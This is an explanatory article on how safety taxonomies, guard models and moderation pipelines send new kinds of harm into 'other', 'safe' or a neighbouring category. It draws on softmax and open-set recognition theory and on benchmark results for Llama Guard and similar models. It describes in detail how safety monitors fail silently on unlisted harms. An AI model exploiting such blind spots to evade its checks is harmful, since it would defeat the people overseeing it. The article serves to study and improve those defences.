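# Default categories in safety taxonomies and how they misroute new kinds of harm

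## What a default category is and where it hides

A safety taxonomy is a fixed list of kinds of harm, each with a definition, that a computer program or a human reviewer applies to text, images, accounts or actions. Companies that run chatbots and social media platforms use these lists to decide what to block, remove or send to a person for closer review. No such list is complete, but every case must get a label, and the default category is the label for cases that match nothing on the list. Sometimes the list includes it explicitly, as "other" or "none of the above". Often it is unwritten, and unmatched cases are labeled "safe" or "no violation".

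The lists tend to be short. *AILuminate* (2025), a chatbot benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories in three groups: physical, nonphysical and contextual. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) says the purpose of a list is to group individual hazards, such as a model providing unsafe advice, into broader categories. Testers can then count failures, developers can collect training examples and platforms can fix penalties for each category, but not for a harm that has no category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) makes this point about safety classifiers that learn from machine-written examples. Developers generate those examples from the taxonomy, so "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution", meaning that the training data cover harms only as finely as the list divides them.

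Some gaps are deliberate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier built on the MLCommons categories that leaves out elections and disinformation because that part of the standard was still unstable. Other gaps exist because nobody anticipated the harm. A novel harm is one that the taxonomy does not define, or one whose new form falls outside the existing definitions. The MLCommons group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies over ten weeks and still expected to update its own frequently.

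### An unlisted harm on its way through

In one invented case, a man has kept some old letters from his former partner's mother, who has died. He asks a chatbot to write new ones in her voice, one a week, urging her daughter to go back to him, and he sends them from a social media account in the mother's name. He asks for no money and makes no threat. Some taxonomies might cover this. For example, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems, includes "harmful manipulation" among its 11 categories. In this example, the taxonomy in use has no such category.

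The request goes first to a guard model, a classifier that checks text, images or actions for safety before or after a language model runs. A classifier is a program that gives each input one or more labels from a set. The guard model that da Cruz Filho and colleagues built has seven categories, from physical harm to nonviolent crime. It computes a score for each category and flags the input under every category whose score passes a threshold, normally 0.5. A request for affectionate letters from a mother would probably stay under the threshold on all seven, and the program would then print "safe". The taxonomy has no "safe" category, and the program prints that word whenever all seven labels are zero.

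The chatbot's refusal rules come next. These are instructions, written out or learned in training, about which kinds of request to decline. If no rule covers writing as somebody's dead parent, the chatbot treats the request as ordinary creative writing and produces the letters.

The daughter receives the letters and reports the account, and her report joins a moderation queue, where cases wait for a decision. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automated tools pick content for human review by severity, virality and likelihood of a violation. A letter that has one reader and resembles no known violation would rank low on at least the last two. She could instead file a formal notice of illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. A person would then check the content against Meta's policies and, if it breaks none, against the law as far as the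 notice gives grounds. The letters might well pass both checks.

### Four forms of default

A default category is easiest to find when it is written down as "other" in a published table. Between January and June 2025, authorities in EU member states sent Meta 1,965 orders to act against illegal content on Facebook. "Other" was the largest of the 16 types of illegality in Meta's breakdown, with 483 orders compared with 407 for fraud and scams. Forty-seven of the 483 were there only because a logging error had lost their type, so the category mixed recording errors with content that fit none of the listed types. Meta also sorted about 654,000 notices from users into just four types, and 286,903 of them went into "other illegal content". After 5,175 notices, Meta restricted content as allegedly illegal rather than for breaking its policies. Of those notices, 4,801 were classed as "other illegal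 content", so that category held most of the cases where the law went further than Meta's own rules.

The content in an "other" category can be common, though. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found that Pinterest listed the content type as "other" for every moderation decision it filed in the EU's public database. Nearly all of these decisions concerned pins, the platform's ordinary posts.

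The implied negative label is "safe", "benign" or "no violation". It is much harder to inspect than a written "other" because it also covers everything that is actually harmless. An analyst at Meta could pull the 483 orders and read them, but once the man's request for letters is labeled "safe", nothing in the record distinguishes it from recipes and homework questions.

A case can also go to the nearest named category. The reviewer who reads the daughter's report may decide that impersonation is close enough. This is misrouting, which means sending a harmful case to a label, queue or action meant for something else. The record looks in order because the case is counted under a specific label, but that label also determines what can happen next. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between EU users and social media platforms, does not accept disputes about impersonation.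 If the platform labelled the letters impersonation and left them up, the daughter could not take the dispute there. Sometimes the designers themselves choose the neighbouring category. da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted to cover leaks of confidential corporate information, but they found no public data to train a separate category, so they put these leaks in the category for personal information.

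The last form is the timeout, a rule that settles a case after a fixed period whether or not anyone has read it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes one that favours the complainant. If a platform does not hand over the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" for the user. It did so 7,378 times in the year, which was 72% of its decisions. A platform that automatically closes unread reports also uses a timeout, but one that works against the person who complained.

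### The label and the action

The effect of a default label depends on the default action, which is the treatment the operator has set for cases in the default category: allow, block, close, or send to review. Two companies could run the same guard model and get the same "safe" label for the man's request. One passes everything with that label straight to the chatbot. The other, which runs a bereavement service, has a person read one in fifty of the requests labeled "safe", so only it has a chance of finding the gap that both taxonomies share.

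A case's label does not always determine what happens to it. The Appeals Centre records its default decisions as "overturned", but these decisions do not bind the platforms, and it does not get consistent data on whether they carry them out. Thousands of users therefore have a ruling in their favour but may have seen no change to their account. On Facebook, the label "other" seems to affect the statistics more than the handling, since Meta says it follows the same procedure for every type of government order, first checking against its policies and then checking whether the order is valid.

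Any action based on a label can use only the information the label keeps. The classifier of da Cruz Filho and colleagues reports scores only for the categories it flags. A request that scores 0.49 in two categories therefore gets the same output, "safe", as one that scores nearly zero in all seven. To hold borderline requests for review, an operator would first have to change what the classifier outputs.

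### Why every classification has one

Sociologists of science and information studied these leftover categories before guard models existed. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a book about classification in medicine, government and daily life, describes a classification system as "a set of boxes (metaphorical or literal)" into which people put things to get some work done. An ideal system would apply consistent principles, have categories that never overlap, and cover everything in its domain. Bowker and Star found no working system that met these conditions and doubted that any could.

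They give mostly practical reasons why classification systems are incomplete. The International Classification of Diseases, their main example, admits only diseases that are statistically significant. An office may also know about an anomaly but find it too difficult, politically or bureaucratically, to build into its records. Leftover categories appear at every scale, down to one author's computer desktop, which had seven folders for them, including "misc." and "remember to look up". Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, later defined residual categories as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent. By that definition, a harm that a guard model labels "safe" is as residual as one that a clerk files under "other".

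*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes the residual category as an act of discarding information that someone has judged irrelevant, useless or outside the system's purview. The first information lost is the reason a case didn't fit the other categories. For example, a survey answer coded "incoherent" may come from a person with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language or someone tired of surveys, and the code does not distinguish them.

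A default category can also hide important items when designers decide what to list by counting cases. The Australian and New Zealand classification of occupations has 77 categories for jobs "not elsewhere classified", with codes ending in 99. These hold occupations with too few workers to list separately. Star observes that this rule makes "Prime Minister" a residual, and that a similar rule for diseases would do the same to rare cases of bubonic plague. The objection applies with some force to safety taxonomies, because a new kind of harm usually starts with very few cases.

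Perhaps the most serious loss when cases go into a default category is the connection between them. In the late 1970s Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer doctors had seen mainly in elderly men, began to appear in younger men in San Francisco. As cases accumulated, health workers associated the disease with gay men, and one early name for it was "gay-related immune disorder" or "deficiency". People who had caught what is now called AIDS from blood transfusions, or while caring for patients, did not fit that description. By Star's account, their cases stayed "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. Each seemed a separate puzzle, though together they would have been evidence about how the disease spread. Star adds that people tend to use a residual box so they can get on with their main problem, and so stop looking inside it. Odd readings become a recognised phenomenon only once they pile up and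 someone notices them systematically.

### Why the error is silent

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless item and a false negative when it passes a harmful one. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the classifier flags. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are correct.

The people affected by false positives tend to notice them. A photographer whose picture disappears from Facebook, for example, can appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, uses this to show that the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, however unrepresentative the people who appeal may be. The man with the letters has no reason to appeal, because the guard model passed his request, and the daughter cannot appeal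 because she never sees the conversation.

The contrast is weaker on public platforms, where other people see content that was wrongly left up and do complain about it. Requests to remove content made up 39% of the eligible disputes at the Appeals Centre, and where it could review such content, it disagreed with the platform 63% of the time. But the Centre checks whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions made with reference to human rights. If no policy covers a harm, leaving the content up breaks no policy, so the complaint is likely to fail.

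Internal measurement has the same limit. Agarwal and colleagues judge each decision against the platform's own policy as it stood at the time. They count a report as proof of a miss only if the platform later removes the item under the same version of the policy. If the platform had written a new rule against posing as the dead and then removed the letters, its earlier decision to leave them up would not count as an error. They also warn that their check on wrongful removals "fails silently" when the automated system, the second reviewer and the auditor all misread a policy in the same way.

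Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages break a listed rule. A classifier flags 55 messages, 52 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 95%, a recall of 52% and an accuracy of 99.95%. Now suppose that 50 of the messages it passed were letters like the man's. The answer key comes from the same list as the classifier, so it marks the letters harmless and counts the 50 passes as correct decisions. If the key had a category for such letters, recall would be 35%. Accuracy would fall only to 99.90%, because nearly all messages are harmless. Without that category, a table of results by category would have no row for the letters.

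Real figures show the same pattern. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, according to Trujillo and colleagues. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015. These numbers need caution because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the EU's reporting rules don't specify what data platforms must use to compute accuracy. They still show that a system can have high accuracy and miss many violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that in one quarter the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram, which is reassuring but covers only false positives. Measuring recall requires someone to search for violations among the items left up, and a person who searches from the list of harm categories will look for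 the harms on that list.

Independent tests do not measure how well systems detect new kinds of harm. Waibl and colleagues built their test of harmful requests from clear-cut cases in their 11 categories and excluded borderline content, which is sensible for comparing products. The best systems' detection rates of 93 to 96% therefore apply only to harms that the categories already cover.

Classifiers often assign high confidence to the wrong label when a case is unfamiliar. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the term "unknown unknowns" for inputs on which a model is highly confident and wrong, which can arise when its training data do not represent what it meets in use. Confidence scores typically don't help find these inputs, and neither does active learning, the usual method of asking people to label the examples on which a model has low confidence. Part of the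 cause is open space risk, the danger in labelling inputs far from anything in the training data.

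## Why a classifier with a fixed list gives new inputs an old label

A classifier turns each text or image into a list of numbers called features, which makes it a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. A closed-set classifier must assign every point to one of the classes in its training data. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing the unknown* that such a classifier divides the entire space among its known classes. An input of a new kind therefore always gets one of the existing labels.

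### Forced choice under softmax

Neural networks that pick one class from several usually end in a function called softmax. The network computes a score $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and people often read that probability as the network's confidence. The probabilities sum to one over the listed classes, so none is left for "something else". Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

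Suppose a platform sorts reported content into impersonation, harassment and fraud by measuring how far each item lies from the average training example of each class. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) discusses a version of this design in which a class's score is minus half the distance to its average. An ordinary fake profile lies 2 units from the impersonation average, 10 from harassment and 12 from fraud. Its scores are −1, −5 and −6, which softmax converts to a 97.6% probability of impersonation.

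Now the platform receives the letters in the dead mother's voice, and nothing in the training data resembles them. They are 102 units from impersonation, 110 from harassment and 112 from fraud. The scores are −51, −55 and −56. The differences between them are the same as before, so impersonation again gets 97.6%, even though the input is a hundred units farther from every class. Bendale and Boult argue that a class's probability should fall gradually as an input moves away from known data, which softmax does not ensure.

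### Separate detectors and the unwritten "safe"

The guard model of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, which scores each harm separately, avoids this forced choice. For a design of that kind with $K$ detectors, the rule is:

$$\text{unsafe if } \max(s_1, \dots, s_K) \geq \tau, \text{ otherwise safe}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from detector $k$, between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The scores need not sum to one, so all of them can be low at once. If the highest score for the letters is 0.08, no detector flags them and the output is "safe". An engineer who measured safety as one minus the highest score would report a safety score of 92%.

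Researchers in open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that encounter classes absent from their training data, interpret the lack of a match differently. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes systems with one detector per known class, which label an input "unknown" when no detector matches it. A guard model's detectors could give identical outputs, with only the label for unmatched inputs differing. But a guard model could not simply switch to the label "unknown", because it has no detector for harmless content and would label a soup recipe unknown too.

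Silence is also not guaranteed. Mendes Júnior and colleagues work out what happens to very distant inputs in one common type of detector, a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i y_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2} + b\right)$$

Each stored training example $x_i$ counts towards "yes" ($y_i = 1$) or "no" ($y_i = -1$) with a weight $\alpha_i$. Its influence shrinks with its distance from the new input $x$, and $\gamma$ controls how fast. With $\gamma = 1$, the exponential factor is 0.37 at distance 1 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. Far from all the stored examples, the sum is practically zero, so the sign of the constant $b$ decides the answer. The region where the detector says "yes" is therefore limited if and only if $b$ is negative.

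Training sets $b$ to fit the known data, and in ordinary use it can be positive or negative. How the classifier treats distant inputs is therefore a by-product of fitting nearby ones. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Mendes Júnior and colleagues, one class ended up with a positive $b$, so their combined classifier would have given that class's label to points arbitrarily far away. Their method makes $b$ negative. This works well when an input that no class accepts is labelled "unknown", but under the guard model's rule, every sufficiently distant input would be labelled "safe".

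### Open space risk

In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure how much unsupported territory a classifier claims. They call the space far from known data open space. Bendale and Boult later wrote a definition that is easy to picture. Draw a ball $B_r(x_i)$ of radius $r$ around each training example $x_i$, and one much larger ball $S_o$ around everything. Open space $O$ is the part of the large ball outside all the small ones:

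$$O = S_o - \bigcup_i B_r(x_i)$$

The open space risk for a class is then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The recognition function $f(x)$ equals 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. The top integral is the volume of open space that receives the label, and the bottom one is the total volume that receives it. A risk of 0 means the label applies only near known examples, while a risk close to 1 means almost all of the labelled space has no known examples nearby to support the label.

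Scheirer and colleagues justify using volume with the principle of indifference, which treats labels as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. Far from the data, this applies to all labels, known and unknown. Probability spread evenly over an infinite space cannot sum to one, so they compare volumes inside a large ball.

A classifier must also get known cases right. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as the search for a function that minimises two risks together:

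$$\underset{f \in H}{\arg\min} \left\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E\big(f(\hat{V} \cup \hat{K})\big) \right\}$$

$H$ is the set of functions the designer allows, and "arg min" selects the one with the smallest total. $\hat{V}$ contains training examples of the class of interest, and $\hat{K}$ contains examples of other known classes. $R_E$ is the empirical risk, which measures the errors on those examples. Increasing the constant $\lambda_r$ gives more weight to these errors relative to $R_O$, the risk from assigning the class to regions without training examples. Ordinary training has the empirical term but no term like $R_O$.

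Without that term, a linear classifier can apply a label to far too large a region. Suppose all the training data lie in a disc of radius 1, and $S_o$ is a disc of radius 10 with the same centre. A straight line through the centre separates fraud from everything else. The fraud side covers half of each disc, so only 1% of its area lies near the data, and its open space risk is 99%. With $d$ features the risk is $1 - (1/10)^d$, which for ten features differs from 1 by one part in ten billion. The risk also approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. Scheirer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs. A raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary, so it is labelled "dog" however far it is from any dog in the training data.

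Adding more classes does not stop a classifier from giving new inputs an old label. If the scores are linear, the softmax boundary between two classes is the flat surface where their scores are equal. These surfaces divide the space into at most $K$ regions, where $K$ is the number of classes. Because a finite number of regions covers an infinite space, at least one region extends without limit.

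Far from the training data, where the boundaries lie depends on very little evidence. Scheirer and colleagues show that one more training example can tilt a boundary and move it a long way in these distant regions. A tilt of five degrees shifts a line by 0.09 units at distance 1 and by almost 9 units at distance 100. Adding one borderline fraud report to the training data could therefore change the label on the letters.

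Open space risk is more useful as a way of thinking than as a measurement. The result depends on the chosen radii, and Scheirer and colleagues present their formula as only one possibility. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, call it a qualitative description, because a designer has no information about the unknown classes during training. The volume of a region is also a poor guide to how often new harms will fall in it, since they do not scatter evenly through feature space. A very low risk can also be a bad sign, because Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier with zero open space risk may generalise little or not at all, so it could fail to recognise ordinary new cases of fraud.

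### Ambiguity and novelty

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a classifier to withhold a label, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity arises when the model cannot learn the correct relation between features and classes, because the classes overlap or the model is too simple. More training data may not help in either case. Novelty means that the input is too unlike the training examples. The cause may be a situation missing from the training data, a gradual change in the world, a broken sensor, or someone who designed the input to mislead the classifier.

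*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and a picture of clothing is novel. Researchers call doubt about overlapping classes aleatoric uncertainty and doubt from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty.

The simplest protection is a confidence threshold, an idea that goes back to Chow's work on rejection. The system accepts a label if its probability is high enough and otherwise holds the case. The table below applies an 80% threshold to the invented platform. It lists distances to the averages for impersonation, harassment and fraud, in that order.

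| Reported content | Distances | Highest probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fake profile | 2, 10, 12 | 97.6% | Labelled impersonation |
| Fake profile that asks for money | 6, 12, 6.4 | 54% | Held |
| Letters in the dead mother's voice | 102, 110, 112 | 97.6% | Labelled impersonation |
| A different new harm | 110, 110, 111 | 38% | Held |

The threshold works as intended on the profile that asks for money, which could reasonably be impersonation or fraud. It misses the letters because they are much nearer to one average than to the others, even though they are far from all three. It catches the other new harm only because that one happens to be about equally far from every average. More generally, Pearce and colleagues state that confidence flags an unfamiliar input only if the input is closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all of the training data is.

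When a classifier measures confidence by distance from the boundary, as ordinary SVMs do, a confidence threshold can do more harm than good on new inputs. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) write in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that an unknown input far from the boundary gets its wrong label with what looks like very strong evidence. Bendale and Boult reach the same conclusion from the formula, since rejecting inputs near the boundary of a linear SVM doesn't change how it labels the open space beyond.

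In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on Dirty-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits to which they had added digits that could be read in several ways. They then showed the networks pictures of clothing and measured the entropy of the softmax output, which is high when probability is spread over many classes and low when it is concentrated on one. Entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but it took arbitrary values for clothing, so it could not distinguish clothing from digits.

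Mukhoti and colleagues also compared five networks trained on the same simple data. All five had high entropy in the ambiguous regions, but on unfamiliar inputs some had low entropy and others had high entropy. A team that trained its guard model twice could therefore see one version hold a new harm and the other let it through.

### Confidence far from the training data

So far the letters have received the same confidence as a familiar case. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that confidence can also rise as an input moves farther from the training data. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These networks are piecewise affine, meaning they divide the input space into a finite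 number of regions, and within each region every score follows a straight-line formula.

The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outwards from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the moving point eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \alpha v_k + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the slope for that class in the chosen direction and $a_k$ is a constant. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows with $\alpha$. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, so this class's probability approaches 1.

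If three classes have slopes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and constants of zero, the first class has a probability of 40% at $\alpha = 1$, 87% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 50$. Its probability rises even though the input is only moving further from the training data.

The result holds for almost every direction, on the weak condition that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, does not prevent it. Dividing by 10 only means that the input must be ten times as far away to get the same confidence. A threshold on the output does not help either. The result does not hold for all classifiers, since Hein and colleagues also proved that in an RBF network, where the influence of each training example fades with distance, the probabilities approach an even split of $1/K$ for each class.

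The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values in a real image are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on valid images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but not by enough to filter them out well. A threshold that accepted 95% of the test photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. When the researchers adjusted the noise to maximise confidence, the average rose to 100%.

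Later researchers proposed causes and fixes. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence mainly to using a single set of network weights and ignoring the uncertainty about them. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) reports that a simple allowance for this uncertainty keeps confidence below 1 on inputs far from the training data, but does not necessarily lower it to an even split between classes. Other designs come with proofs, including the extra class in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023). The problem remains, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) is a recent attempt to reduce it.

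There is also evidence that softmax does better than its reputation suggests. Pearce and colleagues report that its confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with a score of 75% to 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. The researchers attribute softmax's performance to the way a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those features in the usual combinations, so it produces weak or unusual signals in the last layer, and the probabilities tend to even out.

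In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found more generally that networks' outputs drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. They saw this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. The signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank as it passed through the layers, until fixed terms inside the network dominated the output. The constant was often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data.

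Kang and colleagues regard this "backup default output" as cautious because it typically spreads probability over many classes, but for a guard model it could be the opposite. If 95% of the model's training messages are harmless, the best guess without looking at a message is a 95% probability of "safe", which would pass most confidence thresholds. Separate detectors would have the same problem, because if each harm makes up a tenth of the training examples, every detector's output drifts towards 0.1 and none flags the message. These points about guard models are inferences, because Kang and colleagues did not test any. Their experiments changed the inputs while keeping the rule that connects inputs to labels, whereas a novel harm needs a label that does not exist yet. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network.

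Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) write in *Exactness at Inference* that the findings of Hein and of Kang are compatible. On inputs away from its training data, a network may continue to extrapolate in a straight line, or it may fall back on a constant derived from the training set. Limiting the size of internal signals makes the fallback more likely, as do inputs with many dimensions. Rocha and colleagues consider the fallback more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than an obviously extreme number.

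They also tested whether runaway growth happens only with ReLU. Many modern language models use a smoother unit called GELU, which flattens out on one side. They trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the curve $x^2$, and the outputs of 14 still grew without limit in both directions. Those networks took a single number as input, which anyone can make larger. Text is made of words from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up in the same way, so drift towards a default seems the more relevant danger for guard models.

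The letters' distance from the training data may not be the main difficulty, though. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence fails on unfamiliar images less because of extrapolation than because the network's last layer represents some of them in the same way as familiar images. Mukhoti and colleagues call this effect feature collapse. In their experiment, two standard networks placed clothing and digits in overlapping regions, so even a direct measure of distance from the training data could not separate them.

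Training a guard model to recognise threats and scams does little to make it retain the fact that a letter's supposed author is dead. If the model discards that fact, it places the letters among ordinary family correspondence rather than in open space, so a method that looks for distant inputs would not flag them. Pearce and colleagues found less of this overlap between new and familiar inputs in networks with prior training on other data.

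## How guard models handle harms missing from their list

Many guard models are language models whose training text includes a lot about grief and how people exploit it. Such a model might therefore detect a problem with letters written in a dead mother's voice, even if its guard training included no similar case. Whether it can flag the problem depends on the question in its prompt and the answers it is allowed to give.

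### What Llama Guard receives and returns

Llama Guard is a family of guard models from Meta. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, a program calls version 3 by putting the user's message, and optionally the chatbot's reply, into a template that lists the 14 hazard categories, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). The model then outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

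None of the 14 hazard codes covers exploiting a bereaved person. If the man's request matches none of them, "safe" is the correct answer to the template's question, because "safe" there means only that the request violates none of the listed categories.

The surrounding software adds its own default. Mozilla.ai's program searches the model's answer for the word "unsafe" and lets the message through if the word is missing, even when the answer is empty or garbled. Laboratory tests can be stricter. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a report on a guard model from Ant Group, counted any answer that gave neither a "safe" nor an "unsafe" verdict as an error, so its test would penalise the empty answers that Mozilla.ai's program lets through. Mozilla.ai's program does keep any category code it doesn't recognise, so a hazard that Meta added later would still appear in the results.

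In practice a guard can also flag a harm under a label that doesn't fit it. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, assembled 32,460 conversations and sorted the unsafe ones into 15 categories of their own. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A guard with 90% precision and 10% recall scores 18%. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 70% at recognising unsafe conversations, but its average score for naming the categories was 4%. Much of that gap must come from the two lists dividing harms differently. But if an operator's review queues follow the new list, most of the correct alarms would be misrouted because they would have the wrong label.

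### Residual and middle labels

Some designs leave more room for cases that fit no category. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has an "other harms" category in its training data, so a harmful example that matches no named category can stay in the data as harmful, and the model may learn to flag similar cases. The finished model gives only yes-or-no judgements on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. It can therefore flag a harm without assigning it to a category, but an operator can't use the output to collect the cases that belong under "other harms".

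LlavaGuard, which checks images, returns a safety rating, a category and a written rationale. Its explicit default category, "not applicable", lets an operator retrieve every image that matched no other category. Most of those images would be harmless, so someone would still have to search them for new kinds of harm.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The operator chooses between strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode, which treats it as safe. Bai and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages, and measured a recall of 35% in loose mode and 83% in strict mode. The model had therefore labeled almost half of the harmful prompts controversial. Precision was only slightly lower in strict mode, at 90% compared with 98% in loose mode. Strict mode did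 worse on OpenAI's moderation test set, where F1 was 81% in loose mode and 68% in strict mode, according to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another Alibaba guard model.

The middle label, "controversial", helps more with ambiguous content than with new kinds of harm. A model that interprets the letters as ordinary family correspondence is unlikely to label them controversial.

### Fixed lists on unfamiliar policies

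Organisations often use guards that were trained on a different list of harms from their own. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *POLY-GUARD* by testing 19 guards on more than 150 real policies, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and laws. They extracted over 1,000 rules from these documents, then used language models with weak safety training to write messages that broke each rule and similar messages that obeyed it.

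Llama Guard 4 caught 55% to 60% of violations of social media rules, but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act and 3.4% of those based on its data protection law. OpenAI's older text moderation service caught none under either EU law, and none in finance, law or code generation.

Missing categories probably explain part of this, since the AI Act bans practices, such as subliminal manipulation, that general hazard lists rarely mention. But they can't explain all of it, because Llama Guard 2, an earlier model in the same family, caught 53% of the AI Act violations, and the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian caught 79%. A guard can apparently detect harms that its list doesn't obviously cover, and an update can remove that ability.

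However, middling scores may not show any such ability. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 44% to 53% in every area and similar F1 scores. Half of the messages were violations, so tossing a coin would have produced a recall and an F1 of about 50%. Kang, Chen and colleagues argue that bigger guards aren't always better because this model had a higher average F1 than the larger version, but guessing would explain its scores equally well.

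Having a category for a harm doesn't guarantee good detection either. Instagram's rules cover both hate speech and misrepresenting one's identity, but the 19 guards averaged an F1 of 72% on hate speech and 27% on identity misrepresentation. The letters are closer to identity misrepresentation. The guards also tended to err towards passing content. On social media rules, they averaged 70% precision and 48% recall, so they missed about half of the violations.

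A guard model can score zero on a type of harm for reasons other than a missing category. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard scored zero on both spam and hate in UnsafeBench, a collection of harmful and harmless images. Llama Guard has no category for spam, which may explain that score, but it does have one for hate, so the zero on hate must have another cause.

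Other tests suggest that the difficulty lies in the images. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 78% on written hate speech under Instagram's rules. In tests by Bai and colleagues, its vision version reached 65% on a different collection, Hateful Memes. They point out that to judge a meme, a model must read the words, interpret the picture and know which groups are protected. A guard that fails at any of these steps will miss the hate even if its list defines it clearly.

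### SafeEditBench

Piao and colleagues also tested whether a guard changes its verdict when the policy changes. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, starts from harmful images in LlavaGuard's test set. For each one, they used an image editor to make a nearly identical harmless version, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Because the two versions look so similar, a guard can't rely on the general look of the scene to tell them apart. The set is small, and the paper gives its size as 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another.

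Human annotators labelled the images under five written policies. L1 permits everything, so every image is safe. L2 allows sexual content but still bans content such as extreme violence and the promotion of self-harm. L3 and L4 are meant to be close to mainstream norms. L5 forbids even a picture of a kiss, and 59% of the images are unsafe under it. The table gives accuracy for L1 and F1 for the other policies, both as percentages.

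| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
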